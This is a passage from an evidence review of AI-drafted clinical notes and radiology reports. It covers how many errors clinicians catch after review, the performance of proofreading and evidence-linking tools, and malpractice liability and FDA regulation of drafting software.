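Differences in the counting rules could explain much of this disagreement. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Notes written by clinicians would also fail a demanding test. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same group compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Many of the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a clinician might reasonably leave out.

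These audits count errors in drafts, but estimating how many reach the record also requires knowing what clinicians do with the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) has data on both from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians rated 356 of their own AI drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The true share of drafts with omissions could be higher, because physicians could only report the ones they noticed.

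The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If those unedited notes had serious errors as often as the rated drafts, about 0.8% of all notes, or around 60 of the 7,545 in the two-month pilot, would enter the record unedited and with a serious error. The real number could be lower, because physicians probably leave the best drafts alone, and they had no complaints about 68% of the drafts they rated. It could also be higher, because an edited note can still contain an error.

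A small error that the clinician misses can reappear throughout a patient's record, because clinicians copy signed notes and other AI tools summarize them (Sorin and Klang, 2026, *AI Scribe Safety*).

Few clinicians seem to regularly sign drafts without any editing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited, and four accepted drafts almost unchanged. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these edits, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 27.3% medication, and only 7.2% tone or certainty. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

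Clinicians evidently correct the substance of drafts, but Guo and colleagues selected only edited notes and did not look for errors that the clinicians had missed. Self-reports also leave out missed errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

The largest trial does not provide a catch rate either. According to Fox and colleagues in *One note in three*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned physicians to one of two scribes or to usual care, with 48,349 visits in the scribe groups, but asked physicians about errors instead of checking the notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that what appears to be the same trial found modest changes in writing time, and that only one of the two scribes did better than usual care. In simulations they review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes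 to edit each draft, which is long enough to cancel much of the benefit for a short note.

### Discharge summaries after review

Studies of discharge summaries come closer to measuring the errors that remain after review. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested AI drafts of the "hospital course", the part of the summary that describes what happened during the stay. For each of 100 patients at a New York health system, a resident spent ten minutes reading the record. Residents then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether AI or a physician had written it.

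Senior physicians compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing who had written the originals. In 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged that the version that began as a physician's text had fewer false statements. They favored the AI-based version in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest. The gap was usually slight. The AI-based versions were more complete, however, so the AI drafts seem to have reduced omissions but added a few more false statements.

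Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors. They did not count the false statements in the drafts before editing, so the share that clinicians caught is unknown. The drafts also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had to work from summaries of summaries and often got the order of events wrong. Newer models can read much longer records directly.

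*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a hospital in Seoul in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time was 69.5 seconds for writing by hand and 32.0 seconds for editing a draft. An audit of the drafts found one false addition, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

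A catch rate of five in six is encouraging, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also written a note about the same patient by hand in the previous session, with an official break of only an hour between sessions, so they knew the case better than they would after a busy shift.

The audit also found six omissions. The physicians' handwritten notes left out the same items 21 out of 36 times, which suggests that most of the omissions were minor. The published results don't show how often the physicians added the missing items to the AI drafts.

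Editing did not clearly make these drafts more accurate. Independent physicians rated the untouched drafts an average of 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The small drop after editing resembles the one with prefilled X-ray forms. However, it disappeared when the researchers used only the first rating of each case, so seeing the same drafts repeatedly may have influenced the raters.

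Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes included 75 discharge summaries. Physicians reduced the clinically significant errors in these summaries from 13 to 6, about the same percentage reduction as in other notes. But they removed only 16% of all errors from the discharge summaries, compared with 59% from office notes. Length may be one reason, since the discharge summaries averaged about 570 words and the office notes about 430.

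*Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that AI also saved rehabilitation therapists time on discharge summaries, cutting the median from 23 to 10 minutes. In a safety check of 11 summaries, nine had at least one error that needed a therapist's attention. With errors in so many drafts, some would remain even if therapists caught most of them.

### Error type, experience and workload

Two proofreading experiments help explain why catch rates vary so much. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reviews one by Gertz and colleagues, in which radiologists checked 200 reports with seeded errors such as omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups, and caught at least 80% of the errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two residents caught only 39% and 28% of left-right mix-ups.

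| Task | Error | Reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering patient messages from AI drafts | Factual errors and omissions | Primary care physicians | 33% |
| Rating mammograms with AI advice | Wrong category | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| | | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Signing dictated notes | Significant errors left by a transcriptionist | Physicians who had dictated the notes | 49% (net) |
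| Editing AI discharge notes | One invented treatment | Emergency physicians | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Proofreading radiology reports | Mixed, including spelling | Residents and attending radiologists | 80% |
| | | Senior radiologists | 89% |
| Proofreading emergency radiology reports | Left-right mix-ups | Two residents | 28% and 39% |

The highest rates, 80–89%, come from people whose whole task was to find errors, some of which were visible in the text alone. A misspelling can be spotted without the image, but "small right pneumothorax" reads just as well as "small left pneumothorax". I would therefore not use these rates to estimate how many errors radiologists catch when they sign AI drafts. The lower rates are more relevant because a dangerous error in a fluent draft usually reads like a correct sentence.

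The evidence on omissions is mixed. O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reader has to recognize what is absent. The patient-message simulation does not support a large difference. Fox and colleagues cite Bedi and colleagues' finding that reviewers with the source material caught 50.4% of omissions, a higher rate than physicians in the simulation achieved for either type of error. Detection probably depends largely on whether the reviewer already knows the missing fact, as a doctor who has just seen the patient often does.

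Experience helped in every experiment that compared reviewers by seniority. The advantage was about nine percentage points in proofreading and much larger when AI gave wrong advice about an image. This fits the idea that experienced readers form firmer opinions and are less likely to give them up. But even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time after wrong advice on a mammogram.

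None of these experiments varied the workload, so its effect on catch rates is mostly guesswork. The question marks left in signed notes suggest that some physicians barely read what they sign, and lack of time is one plausible reason. Long-term use of AI could also lower catch rates. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which the rate at which doctors detected adenomas (growths that can become cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. This before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes, but doctors who lose some of their own skill would be worse at noticing what AI misses.

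### Checking one claim or a whole draft

No known study has compared how many errors clinicians catch in sentence suggestions and in whole-report drafts when both contain the same errors. Acosta and colleagues inserted errors only into full drafts.

In the closest experiment, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by telling the AI what to change. Direct editing was more precise but took more effort than giving instructions, which introduced errors. This suggests that it helps when clinicians change the words themselves. They can do that with sentence suggestions or by editing a full draft by hand, so the result does not favor either one.

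Asking clinicians to decide on each claim separately does not guarantee that they check it independently. In the mammography experiment, radiologists had to make a single claim about each mammogram, its BI-RADS category, with the image in front of them. Inexperienced radiologists still got four out of five wrong when the advice was wrong, although they might have done even worse if the wrong category had been one of many claims in a full draft.

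Catch rates this low would make the choice of method more important than it was in the worked example. With 0.63 errors per draft and a catch rate of one in three, about 0.42 errors would remain in each signed report, instead of 0.25 at the assumed 60%. If sentence suggestions raised the catch rate to one in two, about 0.1 fewer errors would remain per report. That is three times the benefit of stopping errors from spreading, assuming an error doubles the later error rate. But if deciding so often made clinicians careless and the catch rate fell to one in four, about 0.05 more errors would remain per report, enough to outweigh that benefit.

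## Tools that help clinicians check a draft

Clinicians miss many of the errors in whole-report drafts. Software can link each sentence to its evidence, flag doubtful sentences, or correct some before the clinician opens the case. In principle, this lets the clinician check a specific claim, such as the absence of a left pneumothorax, as they would with a sentence suggestion, but without having to make a decision on every sentence. Most tests of these tools scored the software alone, so they measure how well it finds errors but not how many remain after a clinician uses it.

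### Links from a sentence to its evidence

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, propose a system that would link statements in a report to measurements, outlined regions and earlier scans. For example, clicking on "The tip of the central line lies in the superior vena cava" could open the X-ray with the tip marked. The system is a design from the company Xylemed, without clinical results. They acknowledge that a normal finding may have nothing in the image to link to, and would rely on templates, consistency checks and the radiologist's own review for those statements.

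That exception covers the most dangerous sentence in the invented draft, "There is no left pneumothorax." The software could open the image at the top of the left lung, but it would have nothing to mark there. If the draft leaves out a finding, there is no sentence to attach a link to.

An AI statement can also match the reference text it links to and still be wrong for the patient, as *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) describes. A textbook passage about a normal heart is no help if the patient's heart is enlarged. The paper's method, BRACE, trains models to check a statement against both the cited text and the patient's radiology report. This suits AI answers about old X-rays better than drafts of new reports, because a new X-ray has no finished report to check against.

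Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had physicians test a working interface that uses charts instead of medical images. A language model turns medication lists, home device readings and a short dialogue into a report on how well a patient is following treatment. Each section covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, and the draft flags missing data. Charts appear beside the sentences they support, so the physician can check a statement about rising blood pressure against the plotted readings and edit it on the same page.

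Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts, eight each. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.3%), raised one minor concern and found no safety-critical problems. They also rated the tool from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as their usual practice of writing by hand. The mean rating for time saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. The three physicians' individual means were 5.00, 4.00 and 5.38.

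Zhang and colleagues conclude that review took about as long as writing by hand, because physicians who are responsible for a text check all of it, however accurate it is. But they report ratings of time rather than measurements. They put writing by hand at 15 minutes or more, and it would be surprising if changing a twelfth of a finished draft took that long. The study also had no version without charts and no deliberately planted errors, so it can't show whether the charts helped physicians catch anything.

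### Confidence flags and false alarms

The Munich tool held back words whose probability fell below 0.5. The same idea can apply to whole sentences in a finished draft. *CogRad* (2026) describes a system that gives each generated sentence a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold such as 0.5, the system re-examines the suspicious parts of the image and corrects the text, repeating this up to twice. This could spare the clinician some errors. But a sentence that passes on the second attempt may still deserve a closer look, and the clinician would need a visible flag to identify it.

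*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) suggests how selective an automatic score can be, though on an easier task than drafting. The software moved the text of existing reports into templates. Residents found unsupported content in 11 of 920 reports, and all 11 scored in the lowest 30%. A clinician who reviewed only that 30% would read about 276 reports to find those 11. With so few cases, perhaps a quarter of similar errors could still score above the cutoff.

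Among the 100 lowest-scoring reports, the main error was missing text in 63 and invented content in only four. This is encouraging for catching omissions, but these reports could be compared with a complete source text, and no such text exists when AI writes a report from an image.

Flags save time only if there are few false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of sentences that are wrong. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of wrong sentences that the software flags, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. The share of flagged sentences that are truly wrong is

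$$\frac{p \cdot Se}{p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)}$$

At MAIRA-X's error rate of 2.6%, 26 of every 1,000 sentences, or about 143 seven-sentence reports, would be wrong. If the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it would flag about 21 of the wrong sentences and miss five. It would also flag 97 of the 974 correct ones, so 18% of its 118 flags would be right. The table shows how this changes with other error rates and specificities, keeping the sensitivity at 80%.

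| Sentences that are wrong | Specificity | Flags per 1,000 sentences | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 80% | 216 | 10% |
| 2.6% | 90% | 118 | 18% |
| 2.6% | 99% | 31 | 68% |
| 9% | 90% | 163 | 44% |

If the clinician spends an extra 10 seconds on each flag, 118 flags add about 8 seconds per report. Under the earlier time model's assumption of 2 extra seconds per sentence, sentence suggestions add 14 seconds per report. Flags would take less time than sentence suggestions at 90% specificity but not at 80%, where they would add 15 seconds.

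The benefit of flags depends on how carefully clinicians read the unflagged sentences. Suppose that flags mark 80% of errors and raise the catch rate for those errors from 60% to 80%. If the catch rate for the remaining errors stays at 60%, the overall rate would be 76%, close to the 80% that the worked example assumed for sentence suggestions. If clinicians instead skimmed the unflagged sentences and caught only 20% of the errors there, the overall rate would fall to 68%. That is still above 60%, but a less sensitive tool could easily bring the rate below it.

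### Proofreading the text alone

Language models can also proofread a report without seeing the image. They can detect a mismatch between sections, such as a left pneumothorax in the findings and a right one in the impression, but not a pneumothorax that both sections omit.

In an early experiment, GPT-4 caught errors in radiology reports about as well as radiologists did. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues, in which GPT-4 caught 124 of 150 deliberately inserted errors (82.7%). Radiologists caught 80–89% on average, and the best senior radiologist caught 94.7%. But half of the 200 reports contained errors, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

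In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, specifically for proofreading. They used GPT-4 to write 828 pairs of synthetic chest X-ray reports, each pair with one correct version and one containing errors, and to add errors to copies of 307 real reports. They trained the model on about four-fifths of this material and tested it on the rest.

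The trained model found between 64% and 76% of the errors, depending on the type, and 83–91% of its flags were correct. It did best on transcription mistakes, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion", and worst on altered details such as measurements. Its average F1 was 0.780, compared with 0.538 for the same model without the extra training. However, when a radiologist and a resident checked 48 reports that were supposed to contain a synthetic error (a reversed statement), they agreed that only 30 did.

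The more useful test used 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. Sun and colleagues counted a report as flagged only if the trained model and GPT-4 both found the same type of error, which left 606 reports. According to RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, two radiologists then reviewed 200 of them. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. The false alarm rate among the reviewed reports was 18.5% if one radiologist's confirmation is enough, and 50.5% if both must confirm. Nobody reviewed the reports without flags, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

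False alarms were much more common in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 real reports without added errors. With a single prompt, the model flagged about 190 reports, and only 6.3% of the flags were right. Kim and colleagues then split the task into three steps. A small model removed headers and other clutter, a stronger one listed possible errors, and a separate prompt checked each of them. This reduced the flags to 88, of which 14 (15.9%) were right, without losing any of the true errors found with the single prompt.

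The third step removed false alarms such as one about a liver with "normal morphology" and "numerous ill-defined lesions". The model had flagged these as contradictory, but a liver can have a normal overall shape and still contain lesions. More than half of the remaining false alarms the researchers sampled were objections to acceptable wording.

If each flag takes a minute to review, finding those 14 errors takes 88 minutes, or about six minutes per error. This happens to be close to the earlier estimate for sentence suggestions at MAIRA-X's error rate. Unlike sentence suggestions, the proofreader adds no time to most reports, but it finds a narrower range of errors. Kim and colleagues also consider the number of alerts too high for a busy department.

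Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, report far better results on 95,582 Chinese reports from a hospital in Kunming. Two senior radiologists labeled all the reports and found errors in 4.6%. The language model Qwen3 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99, and 90% of its flags were correct, which works out to nearly 4,400 correct flags and about 490 false alarms. The labels are a particular strength because the radiologists read every report, including those the model did not flag, without seeing its output.

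Different definitions of an error probably explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes and misnumbered impressions as errors, while Kim and colleagues counted flags for typing mistakes as false alarms. Qwen3 was less precise on problems closer to clinical judgment. When it reported a contradiction between findings and impression, it was right 75% of the time.

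In a separate test on 300 reports with errors, Qwen3 correctly identified 96% of the errors and three radiologists identified 45–67%. An answer counted only if it also put the error in the right one of five categories, so the radiologists may have noticed more errors than their scores show. They also worked without the images, which they would normally have.

In a third study, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), detection varied widely with the type of error. A radiologist and a resident made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports, and GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the versions. It found 72–85% of inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent CT after a normal X-ray, but only 34–48% of physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. It detected 82% of wrongly located findings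 in CT reports and 49% in MRI reports. If a report mentions a brain lesion only once, changing "right" to "left" creates no contradiction, so no one could detect the error from the text alone.

The test had no error-free reports, so the false alarm rate is unknown. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the test used a simple prompt, so current models would probably do better on the impossible statements.

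Proofreading tools also vary in how often they interrupt the radiologist. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes one that flagged 90 of 638 CT reports, 80 of them for mismatches between or within sections. At that rate, a radiologist who reports 30 CT scans a day would get about four alerts daily, compared with one every three days at the rate in the New York reports.

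### Checking the text against the image

Software needs information from the image to find disease that the report never mentions. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) built a checker, RAD-LINTER. An image classifier first scores the X-ray for nine findings, and a small language model then compares the scores with the report. It flags a finding if the score is high but the report denies it, omits it or calls it uncertain, or if the score is low but the report states that it is present.

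To test RAD-LINTER, the researchers combined two real reports and two real sets of scores from other patients into four pairs, two consistent and two inconsistent. A program that ignored either the report or the scores could get only half of them right. RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a simpler program based on keywords.

For findings that the report denied or left out despite a high score, however, the keyword program did just as well as the language model (98.2% compared with 97.4%). The language model's advantage came from other cases, such as reports that called a finding "possible". Once the classifier has given an effusion a high score, it is evidently easy to detect that the report doesn't mention one. This test did not measure whether the classifier's scores were right, which is the harder problem.

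Cheng and colleagues state that either the report or the classifier may be wrong, and that they have not tested whether the flags help clinicians. The correct answers in their test came from automatic labels, not from radiologists, and the main test included no cases of pneumothorax. If the classifier and the drafting model learned from similar X-rays, they may also miss the same subtle findings, leaving the clinician without a warning.

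### Correcting the draft automatically

Some proofreading tools only point out errors. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* prompts the model to review the report sentence by sentence but prohibits it from changing the text. Other tools correct the text themselves, which saves the clinician work if the corrections are right but adds new errors if they are wrong.

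An early example, *MedAutoCorrect*, uses the X-ray to find and replace incorrect words. The researchers listed six types of error but left out the two types of omission, so their results don't cover missing findings.

*CheXPoT* (2026) breaks an AI draft into individual claims, checks them against an image classifier, and rewrites the report without the unsupported ones. Applied to drafts from the model MedGemma-4B, it raised the share of reported findings that were correct from 19.2% to 46.8%, so more than half were still wrong. F1 rose from 23.0% to 49.4%, which implies that the share of real findings that the reports included rose from about 29% to 52%. Deleting claims can't raise that share, so either the rewriting added findings or the two sets of reports were scored slightly differently.

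Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation*, describe the most carefully restricted corrections. Their system handles a chest CT scan in four steps:

1. It finds the scan's closest match among the reports of other patients and uses that report as the draft.
2. A small language model chooses up to 24 questions about the new scan, such as whether it shows consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and where.
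3. An image model answers each question.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 edits the draft, but it may only replace, delete or insert individual sentences, and it has to cite the answers that support each edit. All other sentences stay as they were.

The edits raised the micro F1, which pools all decisions about 18 types of finding, from 0.534 to 0.596. The average share of real findings that the report mentioned rose from 44% to 56%, and the average share of reported findings that were correct rose from 48% to 53%. This process can add findings that the draft left out, which isn't possible when a clinician only approves each sentence.

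Before any editing, another patient's report scored higher than all ten other systems, the best of which had a micro F1 of 0.387. Choosing a similar report accounted for about 70% of the final system's lead, and correcting it accounted for only 30%. This split reflects the score as much as the system, because micro F1 measures whether a finding is present but not its size or location. On a separate score for such details, the edits improved the draft only from 0.375 to 0.403.

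One case shows both the value and the danger of edits that cite evidence. A 32-year-old man had a suspected lung infection, and the borrowed draft described consolidation in the right lung only. The image model detected more consolidation in the lower left lung, and the editor correctly added it. But the editor also reversed the draft's statement that there were no enlarged lymph nodes, although the radiologist's report also described none. That edit cited the image model's answer, and when that model reports enlarged lymph nodes, it is wrong slightly more than half the time.

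Wang and colleagues did not test the system with clinicians. A radiologist could review only the edited sentences and their citations, which would take less time than checking the whole report and might be enough to catch the false lymph nodes. But this report also had an error in a sentence the editor had not changed. The impression still described pneumonia only in the right lung, and the ordering doctor might read only that section.

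## Clinician trust and legal responsibility

Whether AI drafts the whole report or suggests one sentence at a time, a clinician signs the report and is usually the first person to answer for its errors. Clinicians will miss some of those errors if they trust the AI too much, and will waste time or delete correct text if they trust it too little. The law can affect how much they trust the AI, because it exposes them to more liability for some mistakes than for others.

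### Liking a tool and relying on it

Questionnaires mostly measure whether clinicians like a tool. Their behavior, such as how often they keep the AI's text, shows how much they rely on it. For patients, what matters is whether clinicians keep correct text and fix errors.

Clinicians' opinion of a tool can be a poor guide to how well they use it. Most physicians in the patient-message simulation trusted the drafts but missed most of the errors. Most of the readers who corrected prefilled X-ray forms distrusted the AI, but the readers' corrections made its answers less accurate on balance. Satisfaction is not a reliable guide to speed either, since the Munich radiologist felt faster but took longer.

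The mammography experiment gives a rough measure of how much radiologists' answers depended on the AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 60 percentage points more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the gap was 37 points. Always following the advice would give a gap of 100 points, while ignoring it would give a gap near zero if the two sets of cases were equally difficult. A small gap isn't necessarily good, because a radiologist could get one by ignoring good advice.

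No clinical experiment gave the same clinicians both sentence suggestions and whole-report drafts, so there is little evidence on which they prefer. The few hints favor full drafts. The Munich feedback included a request for full drafts when the model is confident, and more than half of the Freiburg doctors who tried sentence suggestions stopped using them. In the experiment with constituents' letters, people were more satisfied with full drafts but had a weaker sense of having written the replies. Clinicians may care more about that loss because they are legally responsible for the text.

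### What radiologists say about drafts

Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the AIRead experiment and has evaluated more than ten models that draft reports, is skeptical of them even though her experiment found large time savings and fewer omissions of some findings. In an interview for *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), she described the models as generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. She expects drafts to become part of radiology but worries that radiologists could dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre ones.

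Barry Stein, a radiologist at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, told Palmer that the health system would first try Aidoc's First Read in emergency departments and intensive care. He expected the biggest immediate impact there, partly because those clinicians are probably the most comfortable looking at X-rays. That fits the evidence that experienced readers are better at rejecting wrong advice. But intensive care produces many of the blurred portable images that the Munich researchers warned about.

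Legal worries are common among radiologists even without AI. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European Society of Radiology survey about harm involving AI, in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. The question was about AI in general, so opinions on AI-drafted reports could differ.

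### Who answers for an error

Suppose a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report stating "There is no left pneumothorax", and the patient's lung collapses. In a US malpractice case, the patient would generally have to show that the radiologist's work fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague, and that this caused the harm. Blaming the AI would be a weak defense, because the radiologist adopted the sentence by signing the report.

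The hospital may also be liable, as the radiologist's employer or because it introduced the tool carelessly. The patient could sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but the company can reply that a radiologist was supposed to catch the error. A 2020 paper on UK and Irish law, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold AI developers liable. The paper predates hospitals' use of AI to draft whole reports, and liability varies by country.

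Manufacturers emphasize the radiologist's role. Aidoc told Healthcare Dive that a radiologist must still sign every First Read report, and Harrison.ai describes the radiologist as "firmly in control". A required signature is a safeguard if the radiologist checks the report. It also helps the company argue that any remaining error is the radiologist's.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Most malpractice claims are settled privately, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might judge radiologists who work with AI. In a study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two such cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality and the patient later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,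 study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain case.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the group's second experiment, with 282 people. This time the AI always flagged the scan as abnormal, and the radiologist always overruled it. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

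| What the mock jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The AI found the bleed; radiologist read the scan once, after the AI | 75% |
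| The AI found the bleed; radiologist read it before and after the AI | 53% |

Overruling a correct AI result clearly counted against the radiologist. It is less certain that making the same mistake as the AI helped. Even if all 1,300 participants had judged the brain case, each of the five groups would have had only about 260 people, few enough that chance could easily produce the difference between 56% and 50%.

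These results suggest that a radiologist editing a draft takes a greater legal risk by deleting a true finding than by overlooking one that the AI also missed. A radiologist who doubts the AI's "small left pneumothorax" might therefore leave it in, perhaps adding the word "possible". Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird similarly argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if radiologists find it too risky to disagree with AI, patients face extra scans and anxiety. Fear of lawsuits could reduce missed findings but leave more false ones in signed reports.

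The same reasoning applies to sentence suggestions, since rejecting one can also mean disagreeing with the AI. A court would need a record of the disagreement, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Sentence suggestions could create far more records of disagreement than full drafts. The Munich radiologists rejected about four suggestions per report, which would be about 240 in a shift of 60 X-rays. Most of the rejections were probably about wording, but a lawyer could search the log for a rejected suggestion that mentioned a finding such as a pneumothorax.

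### Telling jurors about AI errors

In the first experiment, jurors became more lenient when they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for radiologists once they know it makes mistakes.

However, the choice of statistic could strongly affect the verdict. Among 97,651 X-rays at Northwestern, the software failed to flag 9 of 33 unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. A defense lawyer who wanted the AI to look reliable could accurately say that it missed such a pneumothorax in only about one of every 11,000 X-rays, while a lawyer who wanted it to look unreliable could just as accurately say that it missed 27% of these pneumothoraxes.

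The relevant false omission rate may also be hard to find for whole-report drafts. A tool that only detects brain bleeds has one such rate, but a tool that drafts full reports has a different one for each finding. An overall rate for the report would be little help in assessing the finding in dispute.

### Reading the image before the AI text

In the second experiment, an independent first reading cut support for the patient by 22 percentage points (margin of error roughly 11 to 33). Penn State says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the published counts give 41%. With the independent first reading, 53% still sided with the patient, close to the 56% in the first experiment's case without AI, so that reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing.

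It is unclear why, but jurors may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had been more careful. This seems more likely than the suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions of the case. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of readings from the effect of their order. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI result, would have shown whether forming an independent opinion first made the difference.

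The participants read a short description alone and answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. The AI in these cases also flagged a scan rather than writing report text. The exact percentages therefore may not carry over to a trial about a drafted report, but the effect of an early independent reading is large enough to take seriously.

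Radiologists also have a legal reason to record a short opinion before seeing the AI's text, which might reduce anchoring anyway. The software could hide a full draft, or hold back all sentence suggestions, until they have done so.

At Northwestern, drafts saved an average of about 29 seconds per X-ray, so a second look at the image that took longer than this would cancel the saving. The first look should add less time, because the radiologist has to examine the image at some point.

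### What the FDA regulates

US regulation of drafting software depends mainly on what the software analyzes, not on how much text it offers at once. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, software that analyzes a medical image remains a medical device. This includes tools that draft whole reports from images and, by the same logic, would include the Munich tool, which suggests only a few words at a time. The American College of Radiology also interprets the guidance as keeping software that analyzes images for diagnostic recommendations under FDA oversight.

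The FDA is more lenient with software that works from the radiologist's own written findings. Such software can propose a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. If a health professional is expected to review, revise and finalize the text, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the 2022 version of the guidance would have regulated this use. He also said the software could make a wrong recommendation that the clinician doesn't catch.

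The distinction makes some sense, because impressions are easier to check than drafts made from images. But it means companies can sell some impression-drafting tools without first showing the FDA how many errors remain after review.

US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA does not consider this condition met for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. The FDA thus recognizes that a clinician can be responsible for checking AI output and still be unable to do it properly. It does not apply this reasoning to heavy workloads, although a radiologist with 60 routine X-rays to report may have just as little time for each.

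### Breakthrough designations in 2026

At least three companies received the FDA's breakthrough designation for chest X-ray or general radiology drafting tools in 2026. The first was apparently Cognita, part of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported in March that Cognita's tool had improved efficiency by 18% in preliminary data. Aidoc received the designation in June and Harrison.ai in November.

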